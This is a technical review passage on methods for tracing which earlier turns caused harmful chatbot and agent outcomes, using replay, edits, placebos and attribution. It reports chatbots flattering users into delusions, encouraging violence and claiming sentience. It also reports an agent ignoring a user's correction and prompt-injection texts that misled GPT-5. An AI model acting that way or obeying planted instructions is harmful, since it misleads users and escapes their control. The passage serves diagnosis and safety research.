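Resampling assumes that the replayed model behaves like the one in the original conversation, though its replies don't have to be identical. A hosted model's replies can vary even at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, because rounding errors depend on how the server groups requests. Shah found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed did repeat its replies exactly.

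A conversation can continue differently even when its prefix is repeated exactly. *The Replay Gap* (2026) reports an experiment that repeated agents' earlier actions in fresh copies of their working environment. In 707 of 708 branches, every repeated action returned the same status code as before. When the same model continued from there, its later actions differed from the original ones by an average of 0.09 to 0.72, depending on the group of runs, where 0 means identical actions. Resampling measures this variation, but there is a danger that the replay itself changes how likely each outcome is.

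Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how such a change can go unnoticed. They saved 24 states of a simulated agent task in which tools sometimes failed at random, restored each state five times, and continued with a fixed program instead of a language model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference.

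The final result was the same in all these runs, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to publish a measured rate of agreement between the replay and the original run, which they call a replay certificate. They found no such certificate in the earlier replay studies they reviewed, including Shah's.

An old chat provides only one original run, but the tester can still roughly check whether the replay is faithful. At each of many turns, the tester scores the recorded reply and 19 redraws on a trait such as warmth. If the replay is faithful, the recorded reply should be the warmest at about one turn in 20. A much higher rate suggests that something is missing or has changed. The rate may also be high because investigators pick conversations that went unusually badly, so the check is more informative on turns well before the trouble.

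The replay may also go through a different product, since investigators would normally use the developer's programming interface (API), while the harmed person used an app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots in delusional conversations, notes that OpenAI describes one API model as the version of GPT-5 used in ChatGPT, but that several mechanisms could still make the API's replies differ from ChatGPT's.

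Sometimes the original model is unknown or no longer available. In the conversations that Moore and colleagues used, 26% of the original replies had no recorded model name. Substituting another model can give a very different result. In one of the security tests, Anthropic redrew from the point where Claude Mythos 5 had committed to a harmful plan. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of its redraws, while Claude Opus 5 held back in all of its own. In another incident, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. Redrawing with a newer model can show whether the same prefix is still dangerous, but the resulting p(k) does not show which turn was pivotal for the model that wrote the original replies.

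## Changing one earlier turn and replaying the rest

In edited replay, the tester replaces one earlier turn with text they choose, has the model regenerate what follows, and counts how often the outcome recurs. This shows the effect of a particular reply, even one the model would almost never write. Resampling A5 in the invented conversation, by contrast, hardly lowers the chance of the letter, because nearly all the replies the model would write there are as bad as the recorded one.

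Shah's software for replaying agent runs has separate operations for sampling a step again, forcing a chosen action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history the model sees, and switching to another model from that step on. Researchers have tested edited replay mostly on tasks whose outcome can be checked, and all the results below come from such tasks.

### Choosing the replacement

What a replay can show depends on the text that replaces the original. Suppose the tester edits A3, which called the user's theory revolutionary, and the letter then appears less often:

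| Edit to A3 | What fewer letters would show |
|---|---|
| Replace it with "Acknowledged" | Something in A3 made the letter more likely |
| Delete it | The same, unless the gap itself changed the later replies |
| Replace it with a correction | A better reply at A3 could have prevented the letter |
| Keep the words but attribute them to the user | It mattered that the model was the one who wrote them |

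Attributing the same words to a different source can have a large effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment on mathematics and logic problems in which models corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from a user, a tool or a memory than when the same words appeared in the model's own earlier reasoning.

Deleting an assistant turn leaves two user messages in a row, which is unusual input for a chatbot. A filler such as "Acknowledged" keeps the turns alternating, but its effect depends on the message before it. After a user lists one more requirement for a program, it is neutral. After "my theory will change history", it reads as agreement, and after a message about suicide it would itself be a harmful reply. When editing a harmful conversation, it is therefore worth trying several fillers and checking that the results agree.

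An edit also changes only the transcript. If a user has already cut ties with their family on the chatbot's advice, removing the advice doesn't undo that, and the user's later messages will still mention it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that such a replay combines a corrected transcript with the consequences of the original mistake, and the two might never occur together. Liu and Li (2026) add in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that, for agents, hidden state and irreversible actions limit how exact a comparison can be.

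### Turn Surgery

In a method they call Turn Surgery, Li and colleagues replaced one assistant turn at a time with "Acknowledged" in sharded conversations, where the user gives the task in pieces. After each edit, they replayed the recorded user messages unchanged, had the same model write new replies, and scored the final answer.

They chose conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. On tasks marked right or wrong, the model had failed when given the task in pieces, despite solving it from a single message. They selected 237 of 977 such conversations before seeing any results, covering five models and six kinds of task. The edits produced 1,440 usable replays, about six per conversation.

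In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one edit raised the final score, and in 100 of those 151 (66.2%), more than one did. On the tasks marked right or wrong, a single edit turned failure into success in 76 of 157 conversations. Averaged over conversations, editing raised the score at 31.5% of the edited positions, left it unchanged at 57.6% and lowered it at 10.8%. If several edits can each improve a conversation, blaming just one of those turns is somewhat arbitrary.

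The influential turns were not concentrated near the end of the conversation. An edit's effect was almost uncorrelated (−0.005) with the number of user turns between the edit and the final request. Earlier edits helped slightly more, but the correlation was weak (−0.139). An investigator who tests only the last few replies could therefore miss the influential turn.

### How much comes from simply trying again

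All of these conversations had gone badly, so a second attempt would tend to go better even if the edit did nothing. Making six attempts per conversation raises the chance that at least one succeeds by luck. If regenerating without an edit rescued a conversation 10% of the time, six independent attempts would rescue it at least once in 47% of cases. The 63.7% is therefore not the share of conversations that an earlier reply had spoiled.

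Li and colleagues ran a control on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B to separate the effect of the edit from that of regenerating the later turns. For each of 219 edits, they also ran a placebo replay, in which they kept the original reply and regenerated everything after it. The edited versions scored 0.085 higher on average than the placebo replays, on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.027 to 0.154). Over all 237 conversations, the edited versions had scored 0.148 higher than the recorded ones.

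Of the 219 edits, 57 did better than their placebo, 35 did worse and 127 did the same. Each comparison uses only one edited and one unedited run, so many of the 57 may be luck. If the edits had no effect, about as many would do better as worse. The evidence that they help on average is therefore that more did better than worse, and a single replay is only weak evidence that a particular turn was to blame.

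A repeat test supports this caution. Li and colleagues took the edit with the largest effect from each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more at temperature 0. Only 43 of the 60 (71.7%) gave the same kind of result (better, unchanged or worse) in all three runs. Smaller effects may be even less repeatable, but the researchers did not test them.

"Acknowledged" is also much shorter than most replies, and a shorter history might help on its own. Li and colleagues checked this by replacing all the earlier replies at once in 264 conversations. One "Acknowledged" per reply raised the score by 0.069, and repeating the word to match the original reply's word count raised it by 0.068. Length therefore explains little of the gain from replacing all the replies. They did not run this control for single-turn edits, and replies with the same word count can still differ in token count.

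Clearing the whole history did not reliably help. Over 2,973 conversations, including ones that had gone well, it raised the score by only 0.027. On tasks marked right or wrong, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 0.223 on calls to software tools and fell by 0.133 on Python functions, where the model may have needed its own earlier code.

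In the 40 conversations with a control, however, clearing the whole history by replacing every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" gained 0.358 over regenerating the last answer from the unchanged history, compared with 0.085 for single edits. The problem may have been spread over several turns. The two edits also differ in how many replies the model rewrites. After a single edit, it writes all the later replies again and can repeat the mistake, whereas after the whole history is cleared, it writes only the last one.

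### Looking for influential turns inside the model

If the model's activations showed which turns mattered, hundreds of replays would be unnecessary. Li and colleagues tested whether they do in Qwen3-14B, on three of the six kinds of task. They recorded the activations at the end of each later user message, with and without the edit, and measured how far apart the two sets were.

Within the same conversation, edits that improved the answer changed the activations slightly more than edits that made no difference. When the researchers pooled all the conversations without accounting for the kind of task, the difference reversed. They also put the original activations back into edited conversations, one layer at a time, to see whether the improvement would disappear. They saw signs of this on one kind of task (describing data from a table), but a repeat on new conversations was inconclusive.

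The amount of attention the model gave a turn also did not distinguish the turns whose replacement helped from those whose replacement changed nothing. The effect of blocking all later attention to a turn differed between the two groups only on the tool-calling tasks. So for this model, displaying the turns it attended to would not be a substitute for replaying the conversation.

### Edits meant as repairs

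Developers usually want to know what would have fixed a failure, so they replace the earlier turn with a corrected one. In DoVer, Ma and colleagues split a failed agent run into its separate attempts at the task. A language model identifies the step where each attempt went wrong and rewrites the plan or instruction there. The agents then continue from the edited step three times. These replays succeeded 17.6 to 27.5% of the time on web research tasks, depending on the task collection, and 49% of the time on mathematics problems.

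Ma and colleagues also use the replays to test the diagnosis. They count a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three replays succeed, and as refuted if the agents carried out the edit in at least two replays but made little or no progress. In one refuted case, the language model had attributed the failure to an agent not finding a file. The agent already had the file open, so instructing it to open the file changed nothing.

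If the agents don't carry out the edit, the test is usually inconclusive, as it was for 29 to 67% of the edited attempts on research tasks. One new instruction was to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down only once. Likewise, if a tester inserts "be more sceptical" in a chat and the model keeps flattering the user, the replay doesn't show whether scepticism at that turn would have helped.

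Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, tried up to three corrections at each step and kept the smallest one that turned failure into success. They report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). That figure is probably too high, because on the web research tasks a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed, and nobody reran it. The model that wrote the corrections had also seen the right answer. On one set of search questions, the full method repaired only 21.9% of the failures, and the result was 21 percentage points lower when the model wasn't given the answer.

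*CausalFlow* holds a step responsible if any one of the three corrections works. This rule would be risky in a chat, because a replay can end well by chance. If one in five unedited replays ends well, a useless edit tried three times would seem to work at least once 49% of the time. Neither Ma's nor Bonagiri's team compared its edits with an unedited replay from the same step.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how much difference a new attempt makes. They collected 536 failed runs from three agent systems and restarted each in several ways:

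| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a suspicious step and continue | 1 | 20.2% |
| Rerun the whole task | 3 | 6.9% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |

The targeted correction clearly helped more than a new attempt. But it also came with advice suited to the problem, which the interventions at random steps and at the last step lacked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the choice of step from the effect of the advice.

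A rerun can also turn a success into a failure. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 39 failed at least once. A rerun can also succeed without fixing the original problem. In one case, the original run failed because the agents couldn't find data on how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. They didn't find the data in the rerun either, but they guessed 30% from general weather patterns, which happened to be the accepted answer.

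A language model can also judge a repair without running it. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint and traces it back through the record. A language model then proposes up to four repairs and estimates how fully each would resolve the complaint. On Who&When, this method beat the strongest alternative at finding the labelled step, by a relative 37% on the short runs and 14% on the long ones. The estimates are still a judge's predictions, with the usual weaknesses. But starting from a complaint would suit a chat in which the user later objects to something the model said.

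### ReplayRCA

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use placebo replays to score how well a judge diagnoses a failure. Small models do office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding customers for late deliveries. A judge reads a failed run, picks one step and writes one replacement action. The software restores the exact state before that step and carries out the new action, and the original model continues alone. The score is

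repair = share of successes with the new action − share of successes with the original action

Each share comes from five continuations. The second share is for the placebo, which restarts the run at the same step but repeats what the model originally did there.

The software removes or shortens free text in the replacement action so that the judge can't pass hints to the model doing the work. This safeguard isn't possible in a chat, because the replacement is itself text. A tester could write a reply that tells the model how to behave for the rest of the conversation, and the replay would then measure the effect of that instruction more than the importance of the turn.

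The test used 62 failures that were unlikely to become successes by luck. In each, the working model had failed at least two of its three attempts at the task, and replaying its first irreversible action unchanged had led to success at most 20% of the time. Still, when Canale and Soulis replayed a randomly chosen step unchanged, the run succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this placebo for comparison, a judge that picked steps at random would have received credit for those successes.

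One failed run shows how the score works. The model had worked out a customer's compensation and issued the refunds, but its email to the customer was missing required content. Thirteen judges proposed these repairs:

| Proposed repair | Judges | Successes with repair | Successes with placebo | Repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email (step 43) | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Rewrite the email (step 43) | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
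| Look up an order (step 34) | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up a different order (step 34) | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Change a refund (step 42) | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The changed refund made things worse, because the run would often have recovered without it. The placebo did better at step 42 than at step 43, probably because the model writes a new email after step 42, while the placebo at step 43 keeps the faulty one. This is why the placebo has to start at the same step as the edit. With five continuations each, chance could also explain the difference.

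Across all 62 failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 judges, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and the lowest judge scored +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of judges was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. There were five failures that no judge repaired, and some of these may have needed more than one correction.

Always naming the last step as the point of failure scores well on some labelled benchmarks but did poorly here. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to act at the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1.

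In a second test, the judge watched the run as it happened. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, it could let the action go ahead or replace it. It could intervene only once and wasn't told whether the run would fail. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points lower on this test than when it diagnosed them afterwards. The other three models given both tests showed no reliable difference.

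Most of GPT-6.1 Sol's live interventions made the working model look something up. They also tended to come early, so the working model still had to make the later decision and could repeat its mistake. A judge that explains failures well may therefore be bad at preventing them. Similarly, a turn that a judge picks out easily afterwards may not have been as easy to catch during the conversation.

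### A placebo for the invented conversation

Suppose the tester replaces A5 with a plain statement that the theory does not hold, then runs 100 continuations from the new A5 and 100 from the original. In both groups, a simulator writes the user's next message, because the recorded one was a reply to the original A5. The letter appears in 30% of the continuations from the new A5 and 97% of those from the original. The repair is therefore 67 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 56 to 75.

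The placebo makes little difference at A5. The recorded conversation ended with the letter, so comparing the edited replays with that single ending would give an effect of 70 points. At A1 the placebo is essential, because the letter appears only 25% of the time when the original A1 stays and the model regenerates everything after it. Without the placebo, an edit to A1 that had no effect would seem to prevent 75% of the letters.

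### Why a repair point need not be a cause

Correcting a turn can repair a conversation even if that turn did little of the damage. Redrawing A5 from the same model lowered the chance of the letter by only 2 points, and the largest increase came at A3. Correcting A5 works because it reverses the effect of earlier turns.

Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the payment would fix the run. Their scoring counts both answers as correct, which suits an operator who wants a correction that works. But someone who wants to know why the agent paid the wrong amount has to go back to step 5.

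The size of a repair also depends on how forceful the replacement is. A reply that ended the conversation would prevent the letter at whatever turn it was used, even if it replaced A1, a sober explanation that needed no correction. The tester should use only replies that a careful model could have given with the information it had at that turn, and write them before seeing which ones work. Using similar corrections at several turns makes it easier to tell whether the position of the turn mattered or only the wording.

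Editing a turn can also have no effect even when that turn contributed to the problem. Suppose A2 and A3 contained the same exaggerated praise, and either alone would have led to the letter. Replacing only one would change nothing, because the other would remain. This may explain some of the 57.6% of positions where Turn Surgery had no effect. To find such cases, the tester has to replace both turns in the same replay.

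## Tracing a reply back through the earlier turns

Testing every turn of a long chat by edited replay is slow, and testing every pair of turns is slower still. Context attribution is faster because it keeps the recorded reply and doesn't continue the conversation. The investigator chooses a passage in a reply, such as the sentence in A5 that urges the user to warn the authorities, and the method scores how much each earlier passage influenced it.

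The crudest way to trace a reply is to remove the whole history at once. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared answers to a user's last message with and without the conversation before it. A judge found that 44.7% of the answers differed materially (95% interval 34 to 56%). The answer with the full history scored higher in 36.2% of cases and lower in 6.0%, so when earlier turns change a reply's score, they usually raise it. A high attribution score therefore doesn't mean that a turn was at fault.

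The finer methods below come from tests on question answering, summaries, planted attacks and customer service. None of these tests used a harmful conversation.

### Removing passages and measuring the change

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of passages and measure how the probability of the recorded words changes. The model writes nothing new. For each altered history, it takes one pass through the text to calculate how likely it would have been to write the same words again. ContextCite then fits a simple equation to the results:

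log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v_i is 1 if passage *i* stays and 0 if it is gone, f(v) is the probability of the chosen words, and w_i is the passage's score. The left side is the log-odds of those words, which almost equals their log-probability when the probability is tiny, as it is for most full sentences. The fitting method, LASSO, chooses b and the scores to minimise

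Σ_j (measured log-odds_j − predicted log-odds_j)² + λ × Σ_i |w_i|

The second term penalises large scores and sets many scores to exactly zero. This suits the task because usually only a few passages matter. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random removals were enough for an accurate fit.

Suppose only A3 and A4 could have influenced the sentence in A5, and the model gives these probabilities (far higher than for a real sentence):

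| A3 | A4 | Probability of the sentence | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 50% | 0 |
| Present | Removed | 27% | −1 |
| Removed | Present | 4.7% | −3 |
| Removed | Removed | 1.8% | −4 |

Without the penalty, b is −4, A3 scores 3 and A4 scores 1. A score of 3 means that removing A3 divides the odds of the sentence by e³, or about 20.

A simpler method, leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time and needs a model pass for each. *AttriBoT* (2024) and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) explore ways to estimate its scores with less computation. Like an edit to a single turn, leave-one-out also misses duplicates. If A3 or A4 alone is enough to produce the sentence, the log-odds stay at 0 until both are removed, then drop to −4. Leave-one-out therefore gives each turn a score of 0, while ContextCite's equation, again without the penalty, gives each a 2.

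Random removal has the same weakness when there are many duplicates. If ten replies contain interchangeable praise and each removal drops a random half of the passages, all ten will disappear together only once in 1,024 tries. Even with 256 removals, the most that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested, there is only a 22% chance that all ten ever disappear together. If they never do, each reply scores zero, even though together they determined the sentence.

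A low score can also mean that the model would have written the words anyway. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared rankings from four attribution methods before and after a model learned some of the information in the context through training. With Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. Similarly, a model trained to flatter might praise the theory with or without A2, and A2 would then seem unimportant.

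### Attention and gradients

When a model writes a token, each of its attention heads spreads a fixed amount of weight over the earlier tokens. Averaging these weights over all heads gives a score for each passage that takes little compute but is unreliable. In the ContextCite tests, this method performed almost as well as ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, improve on the average by learning how far to trust each head. Their method, AT2, calculates

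score of passage i = Σ_h θ_h × a_h(i)

where a_h(i) is the attention that head *h* gives passage *i* while the model writes the chosen words, and θ_h is the learned weight of that head. The training uses the measured effects of random removals. It takes about 64,000 passes (32 removals for each of 2,000 examples), but only once per model. After that, scoring a new reply takes less than half the time of a single pass, and the scores are about as good as those from many removals.

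Gradient methods calculate how much a tiny change in the representation of each earlier token would change the log-probability of the chosen words. This requires the model's weights and a backward pass, which takes more time and memory than reading the text. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) also uses second derivatives and took 1,230 seconds to process 1,000 examples of 2,048 tokens each, while a long chat can be hundreds of times the length of one example.

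Two further methods are designed for long inputs. *TracLLM* (2025) searches for the influential passages and discards unpromising ones along the way. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) starts from averaged attention but counts only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention, because the rest add mostly noise. It also repeats the calculation on 30 random selections of the passages, because attention spreads out when several passages push the model towards the same output.

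They compared these methods on Llama 3.1 8B. In one test, they hid the same malicious instruction five times in texts of about 11,000 words. In another, they planted five passages with false information among the retrieved texts for each question. Each method then named five passages, and the table gives the share of these that were planted:

| Method | Access it needs | Repeated instruction | False information | Seconds per reply, first test |
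|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Weights | 6% | 33% | 8.8 |
| Leave-one-out | Log-probabilities | 17% | 27% | 192 |
| ContextCite | Log-probabilities | 72% | 74% | 411 |
| TracLLM | Log-probabilities | 94% | 80% | 404 |
| Averaged attention | Attention | 77% | 75% | 2.1 |
| AT2 | Attention, plus training | 87% | 66% | 2.6 |
| AttnTrace | Attention | 99% | 95% | 21.7 |

Leave-one-out did badly here, as the example with duplicates suggests it would. AttnTrace did best, but its designers ran the comparison. They also tested it on instructions planted to control the output, which are easier to find than a compliment that nudged the model slightly.

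*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can't get even log-probabilities from the Claude and GPT-5 families, so only the developers could run these methods on those models.

### Why a single pass stops too early

All these methods score the earlier text in a single pass, which works well for a question about a document. But in a conversation, the model's replies repeat and condense what came before, and a later reply may draw on the summary instead of the original. The attribution then stops at a recent turn, and the original source gets a low score or none. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) call this "provenance collapse" in *Tokengeist*.

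In the paper's example, a customer is cancelling a flight through an airline's AI agent. In turn 28, the agent says, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". A single pass gives the highest score to turn 27, where the booking system confirms the cancellation, although that turn doesn't mention insurance. The promise came from turn 24, when the agent decided the customer was eligible. It based that decision on the health reason the customer gave in turn 23 and an insurance entry in the booking record from turn 9. The agent had found the record through a series of lookups that began with the customer's ID in turn 3.

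Tokengeist recovers such chains by repeating the attribution:

1. Score every sentence before the chosen passage, and give each earlier turn the score of its best sentence.
2. Keep the three turns with the highest scores.
3. If a turn is a user message or the system prompt, record it as a source and stop there.
4. If it is a tool result, move to the assistant turn that called the tool.
5. If it is an assistant turn, treat its whole text as the new passage and start again.

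The software follows a chain for up to eight links. It then drops any link whose score is below 85% of the strongest link's score from the same turn. Any of the methods above can supply the scores.

Whether a single pass finds a source depends more on the number of links between the source and the passage than on the distance in turns. In the collection with shorter conversations, among sources within four turns of the passage, a single pass found 65% of those one link away but only 30% of those two or three links away. Tokengeist found about 90% of both groups.

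### What the benchmark measures

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 passages from 685 conversations in which agents used tools to book travel, handle shop orders and do similar jobs. They set some passages aside for tuning and tested four small open models on the rest. A single pass with averaged attention found 11 to 38% of the original sources, depending on the model and the collection, while Tokengeist found 82 to 94%.

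This measure, source recall, ignores wrong links along the way. A stricter one compares every link in the chain with the reference. On the longer conversations, Tokengeist's F1 score for links was 50 to 55%, compared with 16 to 21% for a single pass. It often found the right origin even though some links in its chain were wrong.

Recursion even helped a scorer that only compares the meaning of passages and uses nothing from the model that does the attribution. This scorer found 81% of the sources in one collection and 77% in the other. High source recall therefore shows that a method found where the information came from, but not necessarily what influenced the model. ContextCite measures influence more directly, and recursion improved its results too, but it took about 70 seconds per passage on the longer conversations, compared with 1.2 seconds for averaged attention.

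Language models also produced the reference graphs, which record the turns each passage depends on. GPT-5.4 chose the passages. It and three other GPT models each drew a graph for every passage, and a vote decided most of the final versions. No person drew a graph from scratch, but three of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-5.4's first graphs and accepted 95 as correct or nearly correct. One researcher also settled 52 disputed or borderline cases without knowing which model had drawn which graph.

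### Reading a closed model's transcript with an open model

An outsider can give a closed chatbot's transcript to an open model and trace the reply through that model. The scores show how the open model connects the text as it reads, which may differ from what the closed model did when it wrote the reply. Tang and colleagues used this approach for most of their benchmark, where small open models read conversations by GPT-4.1.

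AttnTrace works well for planted text. Wang and colleagues used it with Llama 3.1 8B to examine texts whose hidden instructions had misled GPT-5, and it found 92% of the malicious passages. Deleting the passages it flagged cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60% to zero. The deletion is an important check because it tests the result on the model that wrote the reply.

Subtler influences may not carry over so well between models. Chlenski and colleagues gave eleven models yes/no questions about short texts and deleted one sentence at a time. For the median pair of an open and a closed model, one model's confidence explained 67% of the variance in the other's, but the effects of the deletions on one model explained only 40% of the variance in their effects on the other. Attention patterns were very similar across open models (about 90%), but they explained less than 1% of the variance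 in the effects of deletions. Two open models attending to the same turn is therefore little evidence that the turn mattered to a third. *AttriBoT* also found that smaller stand-in models gave less faithful scores.

Even with the original model, leaving out the system prompt can change which earlier turns the model attends to when it rereads a reply. Tang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write replies and later read them back. With the original system prompt, its attention while reading was almost exactly the same as while writing. Without it, the three earlier turns ranked highest by attention matched those from writing for none of the tested replies in one collection and for 8.3% in the other. Investigators often have a transcript without the system prompt or stored memory, so they should not treat an attention ranking as a record of how the model wrote the reply.

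### Facts are easier to trace than tone

The Tokengeist benchmark traces facts such as dates, amounts and booking numbers. Tang and colleagues instructed the models that drew its graphs to leave out turns that were merely relevant or that only stated a general goal. But harmful drift may consist of the kinds of influence this leaves out, such as a warm tone, accumulated agreement, or an objection the model has stopped making. In the debates that Ko and Geiping ran between models, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 in the first few turns to 0.69 in the last few, while rebuttal fell from 0.16 to 0.06. An agreeable reply late in such a debate may not come from any particular earlier sentence. Nearly all the long chains in Tokengeist also ran through tool calls, and Tang and colleagues leave ordinary dialogue without tools to future work.

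The agent makes an error in about a hundred of the benchmark's passages, and these are more like a harmful conversation than the others. In one case, a user asks the agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then corrects this to the hotel only. The agent cancels the flight anyway. Tracing back from its announcement of the cancellation leads to the first request, but the ignored correction also helps explain the error. Over all such errors, Tokengeist with averaged attention had an F1 score of 0.66 for finding the source of the error, against 0.16 for a single pass. For finding the correct evidence that the agent should have used, it scored only 0.28, no better than a single pass. If a chatbot warns a user early on and later abandons the warning, a trace from a later reply may likewise miss the warning.

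Attribution also needs a passage to trace. If the complaint is that the model never objected, the investigator could write the missing objection and use ContextCite to see which earlier turns made it less likely. The method can score any text, but none of the tests described here involved an objection the model never made.

### Tracing A5

Suppose A5 contains the sentence "You must warn the authorities about this revolutionary theory", and A4 has assured the user that the theory is real and that they are not deluded. A single pass would probably stop at A4 or at the user's message just before A5. A recursive trace might run like this:

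| Passage to explain | Earlier turn with the highest score | What connects them |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence in A5 | A4 | The claim that the theory is real |
| A4 | A3 | The claim that it is revolutionary |
| A3 | The user's first message | The theory itself |

This trace would show that A5 relies on the model's own earlier claims and give the investigator reason to look at A3. It would probably leave out A2, because A5 repeats nothing from A2's general praise. Yet in the resampling example, keeping A2 raised the chance of the letter by 15 percentage points. The investigator would also learn little about A1 from the trace, because the model had stopped using A1's sober explanation by then.

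Another problem is that Tokengeist treats each user message as an original source and stops there. If the user had written "so it really is revolutionary" after A3, the trace could end at that message, making the user seem to be the source of a claim the model introduced.

The scores also apply only to the chosen sentence. A3 could score highly because A5 repeats its wording, even if the model would have given the same advice in other words without A3. A replay can test whether the letter would still have appeared. In Turn Surgery, attention did not identify the turns whose replacement helped, so an investigator should use the trace only to choose which turns to replay first, and add A2 by hand.

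## Separating the user's influence from the model's

A replay can mislead the tester about the user's part in what followed, just as a trace can make the user look like the source of the model's claim. Suppose the user responded to A3 with, "If it's revolutionary, who should I tell?" If the tester replaces A3 with a sober reply, the user would probably have written something else, but the tester has no record of what that would have been.

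### Three ways to fill the gap

| User's later messages | Question the test answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded messages stay | How would the model's replies have changed if the user had written the same words? | The messages may respond to something the model no longer said |
| A simulator writes new ones | How would the conversation have gone with a user like this one? | The simulator may not behave like the person |
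| None, because the tester scores only the next reply | How does the model answer this history? | The test can't show what would have happened afterwards |

Reusing the user's recorded messages suited Turn Surgery, where the user only supplied pieces of a task. In a harmful conversation, the user's later messages still respond to the original reply, even after it has been edited. "If it's revolutionary" restores the claim that the edit removed, and a later "please write the letter" asks for the outcome directly. An edit to A3 may therefore seem to have less effect than it would have had with the real person.

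Suppose the letter appears in 85% of replays with the original A3, whether the user's later messages are recorded or simulated. With a sober A3, it appears in 65% of replays with recorded messages and 25% with simulated ones. Editing A3 therefore lowers the rate by 20 points when the user's later messages stay fixed, and by another 40 when they can change. The additional 40 points do not measure the user's responsibility, because the simulated user changed only in response to the model.

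*DelusionEval* scores only the next reply, so it never needs invented user messages. Every model also answers the same user messages, so differences between models can't come from the user. In the tests by Moore and colleagues, delusional behaviour ranged from 11.2% for GPT-5.4-mini to 70% for a version of Grok 4.20. The users' messages therefore did not make a delusional reply inevitable. But the history also contains the original chatbot's replies, and with a different model the conversation might never have reached that point.

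### What follows a romantic message

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* used the message labels described earlier to examine which kinds of messages tended to follow others in the recorded conversations. It reports that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience.

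The paper's figure identifies these numbers as odds ratios, which sound larger than the change in probability. The comparison is with a baseline:

baseline = 1 − (1 − p)³

Here p is the share of all chatbot messages with the label. For romantic interest, p is about 22%, so the baseline is about 52%. An odds ratio of 7.4 raises that to about 89%, which is 1.7 times the baseline. For sentience, the chance rises from about 56% to 83%. The formula treats messages as independent, and the researchers think this makes the baseline too high, so the real increase may be larger.

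Even a large odds ratio doesn't show that the user's message caused the reply. Imagine two equally long chats, one a love story and one about tax. In the love story, half of the chatbot's replies are romantic whatever the user writes, and in the tax chat none are. Only the first user writes romantic messages. After one of those messages, the chance of at least one romantic reply in the next three is 87.5%. Across both chats, a quarter of the replies are romantic, so the baseline chance is 1 − (1 − 0.25)³, or 58%. The odds ratio is therefore about 5, even though neither party influences the other. The real ratios also pool conversations on different subjects. One sign of this is that users sent fewer delusional messages after romantic ones, with an odds ratio of 0.4.

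The paper gives two rates for how often the chatbot encouraged users who expressed violent thoughts, 17% in the main text and 33.3% in a figure. The appendix doesn't resolve the difference, but according to the researchers' summary, the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%. The 17% is therefore probably the rate of discouragement, reported by mistake as the rate of encouragement. The 33.3% is still uncertain, because when people checked ten messages that the labelling model had flagged as encouraging violence, the majority rejected the label on seven, and only two of the 19 participants had expressed violent thoughts in five or more messages.

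### Why romantic conversations were longer

The same study estimated how much of a conversation was still to come after a message with a given label:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × label + β₂ × position + error

The label variable is 1 if the message has the label and 0 if not, and position is the fraction of the conversation already over. The ratio of the remaining conversation length with the label to that without it is e^β₁. This ratio was above 2 for romantic messages from either party and above 1.5 for messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience.

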